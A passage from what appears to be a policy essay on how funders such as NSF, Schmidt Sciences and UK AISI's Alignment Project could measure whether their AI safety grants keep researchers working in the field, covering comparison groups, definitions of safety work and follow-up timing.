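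Papers on the funded topic are weak evidence at this stage that researchers will keep working on AI safety, since the award pays for them. Attendance at the annual meeting NSF planned for its project leaders, or at the California gathering Schmidt Sciences planned for its first recipients, is weak evidence too.

Even a good sign, such as taking on a safety student, may only weakly predict that a professor will keep working on safety. Suppose 50 of 100 professors will continue after their awards. During the award, 40 of those 50 take on a safety student, but so do 25 of the other 50, because they have money for one. Then 40 of the 65 professors with a new safety student (62%) will continue, compared with 10 of the 35 without one (29%). Since half of all the professors will continue, the funder learns more when a professor doesn't recruit a safety student than when one does.

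Recipients who hope for more money also have a reason to describe their plans optimistically, which was a problem for Open Philanthropy's 2017 review too. An evaluator can reduce this bias by counting things that other people must agree to, such as a job contract or a place on the timetable.

In the Alignment Project, UK AISI does not pay for training or for equipment meant mainly for use after the grant ends, and it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. These terms are sensible if the institute wants results within two years. But they make the project a harder test of whether researchers keep working on AI safety than a start-up package for a new laboratory would be, because less of the money goes on skills and equipment that outlast the grant.

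Some awards will end early. If a lead researcher changes university during an Alignment Project grant, UK AISI terminates the funding agreement. The follow-up period should then start at the termination, because starting it at the original end date would give the researcher too little time to return to an old subject.

### A field that is growing anyway

Funding for alignment research has grown quickly since 2024. Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects that year, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's first round alone was worth about three times as much. If most recipients of the 2025 awards still work on safety in 2029, the extra money and jobs may be a bigger reason than their first award.

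More funding also means more rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. Suppose an award raises a researcher's chance of working on safety two years after it ends from 40% to 60%. If 30% of the rejected applicants win a similar award elsewhere, 46% of the rejected group will be working on safety. The evaluator would then measure an effect of 14 percentage points, although the award's true effect is 20. The evaluator should therefore record every safety grant that members of either group receive.

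A researcher can also benefit from several funding calls. Yoshua Bengio received a 2025 award from Schmidt Sciences, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, later won an Alignment Project grant. A follow-up period starting at the end of the Schmidt award would include time when another safety funder was paying for work at his organisation.

The growth of AI safety will distort some comparisons more than others. A machine-learning professor can easily move into the field without a grant, since many colleagues and students are already doing so and conferences increasingly cover it. Far fewer economists or physicists are likely to make that move. The Alignment Project funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI. It also funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are working on more predictable ways to train models. If such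 researchers are still working on alignment in 2030 and similar colleagues are not, the funding is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a machine-learning professor, though there may be too few of them to prove it.

The field could also shrink. The two years in Chen's question about an 80% fall in the value of AI companies cover much of the period in which evaluators would follow these recipients. A crash would probably lower retention among both winners and rejected applicants. Comparing the two groups would still help show the programme's effect, but an evaluator who had followed only the winners might wrongly blame the programme for the drop.

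### When AI helps write the papers

Researchers increasingly use AI to write code, run experiments and draft papers, which may shorten the publication delay. This would bring the results forward only slightly. In the example of the award that ended in November 2026, cutting the delay to three months would allow a judgment in February 2029, three to nine months sooner. The award and the observation period would still take five years. Conferences may also take longer to review papers if researchers submit more of them.

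AI assistance is a bigger problem for evaluators who count papers. If a professor spends half as much time on safety after an award ends as during it, but AI doubles the number of papers written per hour, the annual number of safety papers stays the same and an evaluator would see no reversion.

Using the share of a professor's papers that are about safety solves this problem only if AI speeds up all subjects equally, which it probably won't. Experiments on language models happen entirely on computers, whereas a robotics laboratory still has to build and repair machines. Suppose a professor splits the week equally between robotics and safety research on language models, and writes two papers a year on each. If AI doubles the output of the safety research alone, safety's share of the papers rises from 50% to 67%, even though the professor still spends half the week on it.

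Writing an occasional safety paper as a sideline will also become easier, so a rule that counts anyone with one safety paper in two years as having stayed, which was always generous, will become more so. Evaluators could instead ask how many people in the group spend at least half their time on safety, and who pays them. This requires a short survey but measures commitment more directly. A comparison group helps here too.

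### A follow-up that could start now

Funders could prepare a follow-up before most of the awards end. They would need a fixed list of people to follow, a record of each person's earlier work, a definition of safety work, and dates for checking what those people are working on.

The list should include everyone who won an award and a set of rejected applicants. NSF, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI have published lists of the projects they funded, but only the funders know who else applied. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and initially funded 60. The roughly 40 shortlisted applicants who were not funded are the obvious comparison group. Like the winners, they refined their proposals with help from a UK AISI researcher, so any effect of applying should be similar in both groups.

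OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project could allow an even closer comparison. The company gave about £5.6 million and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that this would allow more of the already-vetted projects to win funding in the current round. At the average of £450,000 per project, the money would pay for about 12 more. If UK AISI ranked the proposals and kept the ranking, it could compare the lowest-ranked winners with the applicants just below them.

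With only 60 winners and 41 rejected applicants, the margin of error would again be about 19 percentage points. If the funders together followed 150 of each, it would fall to about 11. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is well placed to organise this because it helped to fund the NSF programme and ran its own call.

OpenAI's 2024 applicants may be the hardest to include. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) mentions a *New Yorker* report that the company had dissolved its superalignment team. If nobody kept the applications, an evaluator would have to find recipients through papers that acknowledge OpenAI's support and miss those who published nothing.

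UK AISI already has part of the baseline. Applicants linked to a career or publication profile and listed up to five previous outputs, by themselves and their collaborators, relevant to the proposal. The five outputs alone would make applicants look more committed to alignment than they were, because UK AISI asked for relevant ones. The profiles are more useful because an evaluator can use them to find everything a researcher published in the five years before applying.

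Applicants also gave UK AISI and its partners permission to process the data in the application form in line with data protection law. Lawyers would need to judge whether this permission covers a study of applicants' careers several years later. In future calls, funders could ask applicants to consent to a follow-up study when they apply.

The definition of safety work matters especially for the NSF awards. Most of the first 11 projects are about robots, vehicles, power systems or other systems that must work reliably in unfamiliar conditions. In NSF's summaries, only Harvard's project and a joint project from UCLA and the University of Illinois mention generative AI or aligning AI with human values. Under Silva's narrow definition, much of the rest would probably count as reliability research. A professor could then continue the work NSF paid for and still count as having left AI safety,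 so the evaluator should set both a broad and a narrow definition in advance.

Keyword searches will not be enough to identify later safety work by the Alignment Project's grantees either. Bergemann and Morris's project includes research on what AI systems should remember or forget. A later paper on this might appear in an economics journal without the words "AI safety", so someone who understands the subject would have to read it to judge whether it counts.

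The funders should then check one, two and four years after each award ends. For an award that ended in November 2026, the checks would fall in November 2027, 2028 and 2030, with anything based on papers checked later to allow for the publication delay. The check after one year would cover jobs, students and new funding. After two years, an evaluator would have enough papers on work that began after the award to estimate how far the professor had gone back to old topics. The check after four years matters because follow-on grants often last one or two years, so by then many people who continued only because of a second award would have had to find a third or stop. Each rejected applicant should have the same checks on the same dates as a similar winner.

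None of this needs a large research team. UK AISI already requires a final report for each project, and it could also ask recipients a few questions in later years. Looking up a few hundred applicants who don't have to report would take more work, but most academics have public profiles.

### Decisions that cannot wait until 2029

Funders have good reason to collect data early. They have to plan new calls now, and AI may have changed too much by 2029 for the results to be useful. Early data can inform several decisions that do not depend on a final retention rate.

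A funder can already read recipients' earlier papers to find out whether its call attracted newcomers. If 50 of 60 recipients had published on alignment before, the call mostly supported people already in the field. That may have been a good use of the money, but a funder that wanted new people should change how it advertises the next call or chooses among applicants.

Decisions about renewal and bridge funding come next. Two-year Alignment Project grants that began in early 2026 will end in early 2028. If UK AISI asks in mid-2027 which students and postdocs will lose their pay, it will still have time to help them or put them in touch with other funders. It can do this without knowing how many professors will still be working on AI safety in 2030.

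By mid-2027, most of OpenAI's one-year fellows will be about two years past the end of their original award. Their jobs and studies could help funders choose between funding students and funding professors. The evidence will be incomplete because some fellows will still be finishing doctorates, but it will be available well before comparable evidence on professors.

Rejected applicants can provide early answers too. If most of those shortlisted for the Alignment Project have posted papers on their proposed topics by the end of 2027, UK AISI should ask how they paid for the work. If they needed little money, future grants could go to people with more expensive projects. If they found other funders, UK AISI may have less reason to run a large call itself.

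Low retention soon after an award ends will be more reliable evidence than high retention. If only a fifth of groups still have anyone working on safety a year after their awards end, that share is unlikely to rise much, although a few people will return. If four fifths do, some may still be finishing old projects or relying on a second grant. A funder could reasonably redesign a programme after a low early result, but should wait before calling a high one a lasting success.

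The objection also weakens the case for funding lasting capacity. A funder that thinks nothing learned in 2029 will matter should put little value on having an extra professor in the field that year.

Funders who want evidence on professors sooner could already run the four-year check on the Future of Life Institute's grants of 2015 and 2018.
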